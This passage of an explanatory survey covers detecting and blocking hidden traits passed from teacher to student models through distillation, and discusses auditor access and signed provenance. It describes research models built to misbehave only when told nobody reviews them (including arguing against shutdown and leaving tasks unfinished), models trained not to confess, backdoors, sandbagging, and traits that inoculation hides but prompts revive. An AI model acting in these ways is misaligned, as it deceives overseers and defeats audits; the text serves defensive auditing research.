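Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the student unchanged, and setting $\alpha=1$ removes its whole component along $\hat u$. In every reported case, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the preference while the student kept its task performance, which could be measured for every task except code. This is good evidence that the direction represents the trait, because the direction was estimated without using the tenth student.

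Larger values of $\alpha$ helped identify the trait. Between about 1 and 5, the preference came back and performance on the task fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned the animal even when answering questions such as what the capital of France is. Above that, it wrote nonsense. An inspector who does not already suspect a particular trait could therefore raise $\alpha$ and look for a subject that keeps appearing.

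It isn't clear why this works. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the formula pushes the student in the opposite direction, so one might expect the student to avoid owls. Egan and colleagues point out that the component grows in size, but that doesn't explain why its sign doesn't seem to matter. An inspector could also try negative values of $\alpha$, which strengthen the original component.

Removing the trait requires more knowledge than finding the direction. The inspector has to identify the trait, write a test for it and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the test no longer detects it. The test's format also matters, because students trained on step-by-step reasoning rarely showed the preference unless the question also asked for reasoning.

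STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait. Another constant feature of the teacher's writing, such as a terse style, could produce one. All the teachers in these tests had a trait, so the results don't show how often a clean teacher would look suspicious. An inspector could run the same procedure on a clean teacher and compare what the two directions do.

The tests also covered only one base model, rank-8 adapters and simple animal preferences. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. Backdoors will probably be difficult to detect this way, because a student trained on text without the trigger picks up very little of the backdoor, so the students would share almost no trace of it.

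### Limited-parameter fine-tuning: see what the student learns too easily

An inspector who suspects a particular behaviour can test how easily the student learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour, without any trigger, while updating only a small random subset of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations may need only a small change to show it everywhere. A control model has to learn more, which is difficult when so few parameters can change.

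They usually trained for 100 steps and had a judge model score answers to new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn in general, they divided the score by the one reached with all the parameters:

$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a share }p}{\text{score after training everything}}.$$

If the judge gives 32 points after training 5% of the parameters and 50 after training all of them, $R$ is 0.64. The choice of $p$ matters because no model learns anything when too few parameters are trained, and the control catches up when too many are.

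Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model always behaved well, and the other misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Depending on the pair, the second model endorsed faulty reasoning, ignored obvious dangers, left tasks unfinished, argued against being shut down or recommended harmful quick fixes. None of ten attacks, including prefilled answers and raw text completion, distinguished the two models, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs.

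They then compared the five misbehaving models with one another, without the controls. Four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as well with 5% of the parameters as with all the parameters, but did much worse on the other behaviours. None of the five learned to leave tasks unfinished with 5% of the parameters, including the model that already did so.

The next test used seven AuditBench models trained on conversations and then trained not to confess, with the original Qwen3-14B as the control. This time the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, for example, they showed an assistant dismissing companies' internal safety checks. The method separated all seven models from the control, most clearly when it trained 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters.

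That is much better than the automated investigator's 22.2% on the hardest AuditBench models, but the two tasks are very different. The investigator had to discover the behaviour, while Kane and colleagues already knew it and used that knowledge to write their examples. They had also kept a model only if it clearly showed its behaviour.

Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses distress after a long conversation, and it learned to do so from the first message with fewer parameters than similar Qwen and OLMo models needed. The required share was 15% to 25% in that comparison but only 5% in another, so an inspector should try several values.

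Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. An earlier large-scale search found prompts that made it do this, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The contrast may not come entirely from hidden behaviour. Safety training probably discourages recommending drugs more strongly than making false claims about code, so recommending drugs may be harder to learn for that reason alone. Dividing by the score after full training corrects for how far a model can learn a behaviour, but not for how hard it is to start learning it. Running the same three tests on a similar model that doesn't make false claims about code would help show whether safety training explains part of the contrast.

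Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or wrongly reports one. A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger. The computing time is manageable for small models, at 14 to 89 minutes per run on one high-end processor for the Qwen3-8B pairs. Testing 20 behaviours at three parameter shares, on both a student and a control, would take 120 runs, or 28 to 178 processor-hours.

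For a distilled student, the most informative control is a model trained on the same prompts with a clean teacher. If only the base model is available for comparison, the student might learn a behaviour faster than the base just because distillation made it better at that kind of task. Also training both models on a few unrelated behaviours would help to reveal this.

The table compares what each method requires.

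| Method | What the inspector needs | What the inspector must know about the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Activations from the student and its base model | Nothing, but the trait must leave a trace on ordinary text |
| Logit differences | Logits from both models and a shared vocabulary | Nothing, with the same condition |
| Comparison of answers | Answers from both models | Nothing, but the prompts must bring the trait out |
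| Weight differences | The weights of both models | Nothing, but the inspector must recognise a relevant word in the results |
| STIFLE | The teacher, the base model's weights and several training runs | Nothing to find a direction, but enough to test for the trait before removing it |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The ability to train part of the student, and a control model or control behaviours | Enough to write examples of the behaviour or something close to it, but not the trigger |

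## Block the transfer, and decide who may have checkpoints

These comparisons start after a trait has reached the student. A developer who distrusts a teacher can try to stop the trait earlier by changing how the student is trained. The teacher's owner can decide how much access outsiders get, from the model's full weights to only its answers. Both choices affect inspection, because some training methods make a trait harder to find without removing it, and access limits that keep out competitors usually keep out auditors too.

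### Choose a teacher with a different base model

Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so the simplest defence is to use a teacher with a different one. This works even if nobody knows what the trait is. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence under conditions meant to favour transfer. Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers each wrote 40,000 number lists when prompted to love owls, and another 40,000 when prompted to be malicious. For each student, the researchers kept the 10,000 lists whose probability under that student's starting model rose most when they added the trait prompt. The table shows the percentage of the trained students' answers that named owls or were malicious.

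| Student | Owls, same-model teacher | Owls, other teachers | Malice, same-model teacher | Malice, other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0–2.1 | 45.2 | 0.0–0.4 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Gemma | 29.3 | 1.5–2.1 | 8.2 | 0.2–0.4 |

Llama didn't pick up malice even from a Llama teacher, so only the other two rows are informative for malice. In five of the six mixed pairs for owls, the selected lists fitted the trait prompt better before training than the same-model lists did. A good fit before training therefore doesn't mean a dataset will carry a trait into a different model.

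Ordinary compression already provides some of this protection, because the small student usually starts from its own weights. The protection is absent when a developer distils several specialists back into the model they all came from.

The defence is much weaker for prose. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues transferred biases between model families using only a set of concise answers, and none of their defences reliably detected the biases in that data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites other researchers who got a similar result and suggested that Cloud and colleagues' attempts across models mostly failed partly because they used number lists. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe behaviour passed between families through filtered records of agents at work. Google DeepMind's Gemini student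 also acquired its date confusion from a teacher with different starting weights.

Putting extra models between teacher and student is not a reliable way to block the transfer of a hidden trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* studied chains in which each student taught the next. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the rest of the chain.

### Name the trait while the student trains

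Inoculation prompting adds a description of the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 30,000 number lists from an owl-loving GPT-4.1. Ordinary training on the lists raised the share of the student's answers naming the owl from about 10% to 25%. When each training example came with a system prompt such as "You really love owls", the student didn't learn the preference.

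A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher is the base model with prompt $c$, and the student, a copy of that base model with weights $\theta_0$, trains with the same prompt in place. The average gradient on the teacher's unfiltered answers is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid c,x)\big]_{\theta=\theta_0}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid c,x)\Big|_{\theta_0}=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

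Context distillation works by withholding $c$ from the student. Inoculation gives the student $c$, so it already predicts the teacher as well as possible, and training doesn't change it in any consistent direction.

Tan and colleagues explain the effect similarly, saying that if the prompt makes a trait unsurprising, training on that trait puts less pressure on the model to change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt "You hate owls" also blocked the preference, while a prompt about loving birds did not. They suspect that the student mostly learns to give the word "owl" more weight. The developer also had to know which animal to name in the prompt. Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary.

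Broader traits need less precise prompts. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced general misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on odd tastes in art. Tan and colleagues also built a backdoor from 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples. A prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" largely disabled the backdoor, even though the prompt didn't give the trigger or mark the poisoned examples. Prompts that mentioned only evil weakened the backdoor much less.

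Inoculated models did about as well on knowledge and science tests as models with ordinary fine-tuning, so they lost little general ability. But inoculation can also interfere with traits that developers want the model to learn. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers in capitalised Spanish, a prompt meant to block the Spanish also made the model worse at learning to use capitals.

An inoculated model may still have the trait, which is a drawback for an inspector. In the insecure-code models, the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" brought back some of it. Inoculation can therefore turn a trait that appears everywhere into one that appears only under some prompts. An inspector should ask for every inoculation prompt the developer used, then test the student with those prompts and looser versions of them.

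### Remove or limit the signal

Another approach is to leave divergence tokens out of the loss, as Schrodi and colleagues did. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tests this independently on a different kind of trait, a teacher's bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, and the remaining shift was within the noise.

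Masking should do little harm to the student's training, because the student still learns from nearly every token. But to find the tokens to mask, the developer has to compare the teacher's predictions with those of a teacher that has a different trait. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a good idea of what to look for.

A developer with access to activations can remove the steering vector instead. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, removing it from the teacher while it wrote worked much better than removing it from the finished student, but a developer who buys text from someone else's teacher can't do this. Calculating the vector also requires the trait prompt, or something close to it. How much the removal harms other skills depends on what else the direction affects. Removing a direction for "terse and hostile", for example, might also reduce brevity where it is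 wanted.

Blank and colleagues also found that the student did not acquire the vector when trained with plain gradient descent. A few adapter weights had very large gradients, and these overwhelmed the small, consistent push towards the trait. Adam rescales each weight's update, so the push still has an effect. But giving up Adam is an unattractive defence, because plain gradient descent trains language models poorly.

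Liu and colleagues let the student train normally but limit its movement towards a named trait. Before training, they choose a fixed set of questions and answers and find a weighting $w$ of the answers' log-probabilities that separates the model with the trait prompt from the model without it. During training, they track the drift

$$\delta=w^\top(\ell_\theta-\ell_{\theta_0}),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\theta_0}$ are those log-probabilities for the current student and the base model. If $\delta$ leaves a narrow corridor, they add a penalty proportional to the square of the distance outside it. With a corridor from −0.2 to 0.2, a drift of 0.1 costs nothing and a drift of 0.5 costs $0.3^2=0.09$ times the penalty's weight.

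With Qwen, the corridor lowered the share of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. The share of answers naming owls fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the 1.1% before training. Accuracy on the number task changed by no more than 0.14 points. With Llama, the corridor lowered accuracy by about four points in the preference runs, and only the preference for owls had transferred noticeably without it.

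The corridor held the average measured drift at 0.00, but the student still gave malicious answers 6.4% of the time, up from none before training. The fixed questions evidently didn't capture the whole trait, so an inspector shouldn't accept a drift reading near zero in place of a behavioural test.

### Block a trait nobody has identified

Egan and colleagues point out that inoculation, token masking and vector removal all require the developer to know what the trait is. STIFLE avoids this requirement but needs several trained students. Two other defences act during training and don't require the developer to specify a trait.

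*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes liminal training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}+\lambda(t)\,T^2\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0,k}\,\big\|\,p_{\theta,k}\big).$$

The sum runs over the positions in the teacher's answers, and both distributions use temperature $T=2$. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero. This schedule is meant to keep the student close to the base model early on, then let it learn the task.

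Averaged across five models and over the course of training, number lists from animal-loving teachers raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.0 percentage points. With liminal training, the rise was 0.2 points. When the teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rise was 3.3 points without liminal training and 0.85 with it. Liminal training also reduced the average gain in mathematics from 23.0 points to 22.2, though Llama-3-8B's gain fell much more, from 34.8 points to 27.5.

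The timing of the penalty matters a great deal. In another experiment, a small Qwen student trained on mathematics solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French. The developers wanted the student to learn the mathematics but not the French. Because the French is visible in the data, the experiment tests separating style from skill rather than subliminal learning.

| Penalty | Answers in French to English questions | Mathematics score |
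|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Liu and colleagues are less favourable to this kind of penalty. In their comparison, a KL penalty strong enough to match the corridor on malicious answers lowered task accuracy by about 12 points. The table suggests that a better schedule might reduce that loss, though the tasks are different. In the five-model study, attempts to pass on misalignment as well didn't succeed reliably, so the study doesn't show whether liminal training blocks a dangerous trait. Liminal training also can't remove anything that the base model already had.

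Consensus distillation uses several datasets for the same task, collected from different sources. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one copy of the base model on each dataset. The copies then generate new answers together, one token at a time, and a fresh student trains on those answers. The hope is that all the sources teach the wanted skill but have different side effects.

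Whether a trait is blocked depends on the rule for combining the copies' probabilities. Suppose the only possible words are "panda" and "dog", and the base model gives "panda" a probability of 2%. A copy trained on tainted data gives it 40%, and a clean copy still gives it 2%. Averaging the two copies gives "panda" 21%. The minimum rule takes the lower probability for each word, 2% for "panda" and 60% for "dog", and rescales them to total 100%, so "panda" gets $0.02/0.62\approx3.2\%$. The base-relative rule changes the base model's probability only if every copy moved it in the same direction. The clean copy didn't move it, so "panda" stays at 2%.

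Narang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty towards all the copies can't, by itself, stop one tainted copy from raising the probability. The penalty produces an arithmetic or a geometric average of the copies' probabilities, which is 21% or about 10% in this example. Their proof doesn't count against liminal training, because that method pulls the student towards the untouched base model.

In one test, two sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One source also contained number lists from a teacher that preferred pandas, and the other contained lists from a teacher that preferred eagles. With the base-relative rule, the final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke and named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model. Training on the pooled data, or averaging the copies' adapters, left more of the animal preferences in the student.

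A more practical test used four copies that had all learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them had also trained on bad medical advice. The students classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model. The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of their medical answers.

Requiring all copies to agree can also remove skills you want to keep. When one of four sources contained no jokes, the minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. Accepting agreement between any three copies raised the count to 104. But in the medical test, the three-copy rule led to bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three copies had learned to give it.

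The method also takes more compute, since the developer has to fine-tune every copy and run all of them for each new token. And it needs real variety among the sources. If the same teacher wrote all the datasets, every copy may learn its trait, and the consensus will preserve it. A supplier who sells under several names could cause this on purpose.

### What each access restriction closes

These defences are for developers who control the student's training. When outsiders train a student, the teacher's owner controls only what it gives them. The restrictions below don't protect students the owner distils itself, because its own staff have access to everything.

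**Weights.** Keeping the weights private stops outsiders from fine-tuning the teacher directly, which would carry over every trait and backdoor it has. It also stops them from computing full logits or generating unlimited text on their own machines. It doesn't stop a trait from passing through text that the owner sells. Cloud and colleagues' GPT teachers had closed weights, and their number lists still passed on a preference for owls.

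Withholding the base model prevents outsiders from starting a student from the same base as the teacher, which blocks the main route for subliminal learning from numbers. But a fine-tuning service reopens that route, because customers can train a model with the same base without seeing its weights. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT students this way. Withholding the base model is also weaker protection if the student learns from prose or logits, because both have carried traits between different models.

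Withholding logits blocks many backdoors that have no examples in the data, as Mansurov and colleagues' comparison of text and logits showed. Withholding them doesn't block personas, preferences or benchmark knowledge, which all pass through text.

A determined buyer could estimate the missing probabilities by sampling the same position again and again. Measuring a 1% probability with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about

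$$\frac{0.01\times0.99}{0.002^2}\approx2{,}475$$

samples. For 3,000 answers of 100 tokens each, that comes to roughly 740 million samples, so withholding logits is a real obstacle. Some services do return a few of them. Narang and colleagues ran their consensus rules on the shortened lists of log-probabilities available for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6. Those lists were so short that two differently prompted versions of a model often had no token in common, and they should carry much less than the 1,000 logits per position that Mansurov and colleagues used.

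**Visible reasoning.** Hiding the teacher's reasoning keeps outsiders from training on it. How much that helps depends on the model. In the liminal-training experiments, worked solutions passed animal preferences to Gemma 3 4B more strongly than number lists did, with average rises of 13.3 and 2.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, number lists had the larger effect, with an average rise of 9.1 points compared with 0.3 for worked solutions. A trait that also affects the teacher's final answers will still be passed on through them.

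An owner could go further and return only scores, for example by letting outsiders use the model as a judge, but hidden traits may still get through. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on their own answers, each scored once by a judge model, and the students picked up the judge's hidden trait. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in reward between judges. They also detected no transfer when the judge and the students had different base models, so using a different base helps here too.

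**Limits on bulk outputs**, which cap how much text one customer can collect, would restrict every route that depends on the teacher's answers if companies could enforce them. Companies use terms of service, regional bans and account closures for suspicious activity, and the events of 2026 give some evidence of how well these measures work.

### Unauthorised distillation in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. It also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of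 Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly when the article was published.

OpenAI made a similar complaint. According to the policy site Just Security, it told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

The dispute reached governments in September, when several US agencies issued a joint advisory on the subject. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

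The two sides disagree about whether the practice is wrong, and the American figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Still, Anthropic is well placed to count traffic on its own service, and by reporting the count it admitted that its restrictions had failed on a large scale. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is hard to distinguish from a busy programmer's use. Anthropic eventually noticed, but an owner that detects a campaign after millions of exchanges can't recover the text its model has already sent.

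Stopping direct collection may not be enough. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but conversations bought from third parties are harder to block. The buyer of those conversations never has an account with the teacher's owner. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents had found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

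Restrictions that slow the copying of skills may do nothing to stop the copying of traits, because traits can need much less data. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 lists of numbers to pass a strong preference for cats from one model to another. At 670 exchanges per account, 39 accounts could collect that many. This calculation overstates the risk from number lists, since an outsider's student model wouldn't share Claude's base model. But the accused laboratories would presumably have wanted ordinary answers and code, and ordinary prose passes traits between different models better than number lists do.

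The disputes also make the resulting student harder to inspect. A developer that used a teacher without permission has a strong reason not to name it, and an inspector who doesn't know which teacher was used can't test it or find out what system prompt it had. If a developer says its training text came from "licensed conversations", the inspector should ask which models took part in them.

### What auditors lose

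Owners restrict access mainly to keep out competitors and attackers, but outside auditors face the same restrictions. Without the weights and the base model, auditors can't make most of the comparisons between models. A cap on bulk outputs can also prevent them from running the thousands of varied prompts needed to catch a rare behaviour.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should have access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, so that they can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also wanted auditors to see the developer's training data, methods and internal test results, which they called outside-the-box access. Auditors should state what access they had when they publish, since readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing that.

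Later evidence partly supports this. Minder and colleagues' auditors did far better with activation differences than with chat alone, and AISI's blue team caught a sandbagging model only after it could train the models. But the best tools in AuditBench were all black-box, and on its hardest models the white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee a better audit. The gains are clearest when the auditor can compare the student with another model or train it, and a developer could arrange both without giving away a copy of the model.

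Security, however, is a reason to limit who holds checkpoints. Anyone who copies the weights can also get the logits, the activations and unlimited text, and no later restriction can undo that. Giving a checkpoint to another auditor also adds a place it could be stolen from. This argument doesn't apply to models whose weights are already public. The developer of such a model only has to decide whether to release the base model, earlier checkpoints and records too.

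Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to address the security concern. Supervised access, fine-tuning interfaces and signed records each give an auditor some of the benefits of full access, with less risk to the model's owner.

### Supervised access

Under supervised access, the model stays on the developer's machines and the auditor runs tests there, in person or by submitting code. The auditor can use nearly every method that needs weights, including comparison with the base model, without receiving a copy of the model.

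The developer does have to control what it releases. Raw activations from the last layer are almost as good as logits, because multiplying them by the stored token vectors turns them into logits. Averages reveal far less. Minder and colleagues' method needs only the activation difference at five token positions, averaged across 10,000 texts. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that is 20,480 numbers, compared with billions of weights. A developer could reasonably release those averages and withhold the raw activations.

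The main objection is that the auditor depends on the developer, who chooses which checkpoint to load and can watch which tests the auditor runs. The developer could then train later models to pass those tests. The auditor can reduce this risk by saving some tests for models the developer hasn't yet trained, but it also needs an independent way to check that the model it tests is the one the public will use.

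### Fine-tuning interfaces

With a fine-tuning interface, the auditor can upload examples and query the resulting model. This is enough to train control students, or to test whether a suspicious dataset passes a trait to the developer's own base model or whether training on one correct example restores a concealed ability.

Many existing interfaces would be poorly suited to this. Limited-parameter fine-tuning requires training a chosen share of the weights on blatant examples of bad behaviour, and a commercial provider may not let users choose that share or upload such examples. The provider may also keep its training method secret, as OpenAI does.

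Opening such an interface to everyone has its own risks. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training without reducing its general ability, and others in which customers could hide the harmful purpose of their training data. The interface also gives every customer a student model with the same base as the teacher. A sensible compromise is to give approved auditors a separate interface with more settings and weaker data filters, but not allow them to deploy the resulting models.

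### Signed records of origin

A signed record states where a model came from in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. The developer runs each file through a hash function $H$, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A useful record for a distilled student would contain

$$R=\big(H(\text{student}),\;H(\text{teacher}),\;H(\text{base}),\;H(\text{data}),\;\text{training settings}\big),$$

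and the developer would sign $R$ with a secret key that matches a public one. The settings should include the system prompts, the loss, any masked tokens and any adapters merged before release.

Such a record reveals no weights, so it poses almost no security risk to the owner. An inspector could use it to see at once whether teacher and student share a base model, which is often unclear from product names. It also solves part of the problem with supervised access. The auditor can compute the fingerprint of the model on the developer's machine, and users can later compare it with that of the model they download. Users who can reach a model only through a website still have to trust the developer to run the right file.

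A signature proves who made a record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. A developer that trained on forbidden outputs can leave them out, and the signature will still be valid. An honest developer's record may also have gaps, because a developer that bought text from a commercial service knows the product's name but can't fingerprint a checkpoint it doesn't have access to. To fill that gap, the service would have to sign its outputs, or at least publish fingerprints of the models behind each product name.

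Watermarks can be used to check a developer's record against the student itself. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes work from 2024 in which researchers slightly biased a teacher's choice of tokens as it wrote, and the pattern survived in a student trained on the text. A teacher's owner could therefore test whether a student learned from its outputs, even if the developer's record omits that teacher, but only if the owner watermarked the text before selling it. Paraphrasing might weaken the watermark, and the test identifies the teacher but not which of its traits the student acquired.

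For most distilled students, the best compromise would be to give the auditor supervised access to the student and its base model, and signed fingerprints of both. The auditor could then make the comparisons that have worked best and know which files they apply to, while the developer keeps its weights. Access to the teacher is harder to arrange when another company owns it, and so far the owners of the most widely copied teachers have had more reason to restrict access than to extend it.
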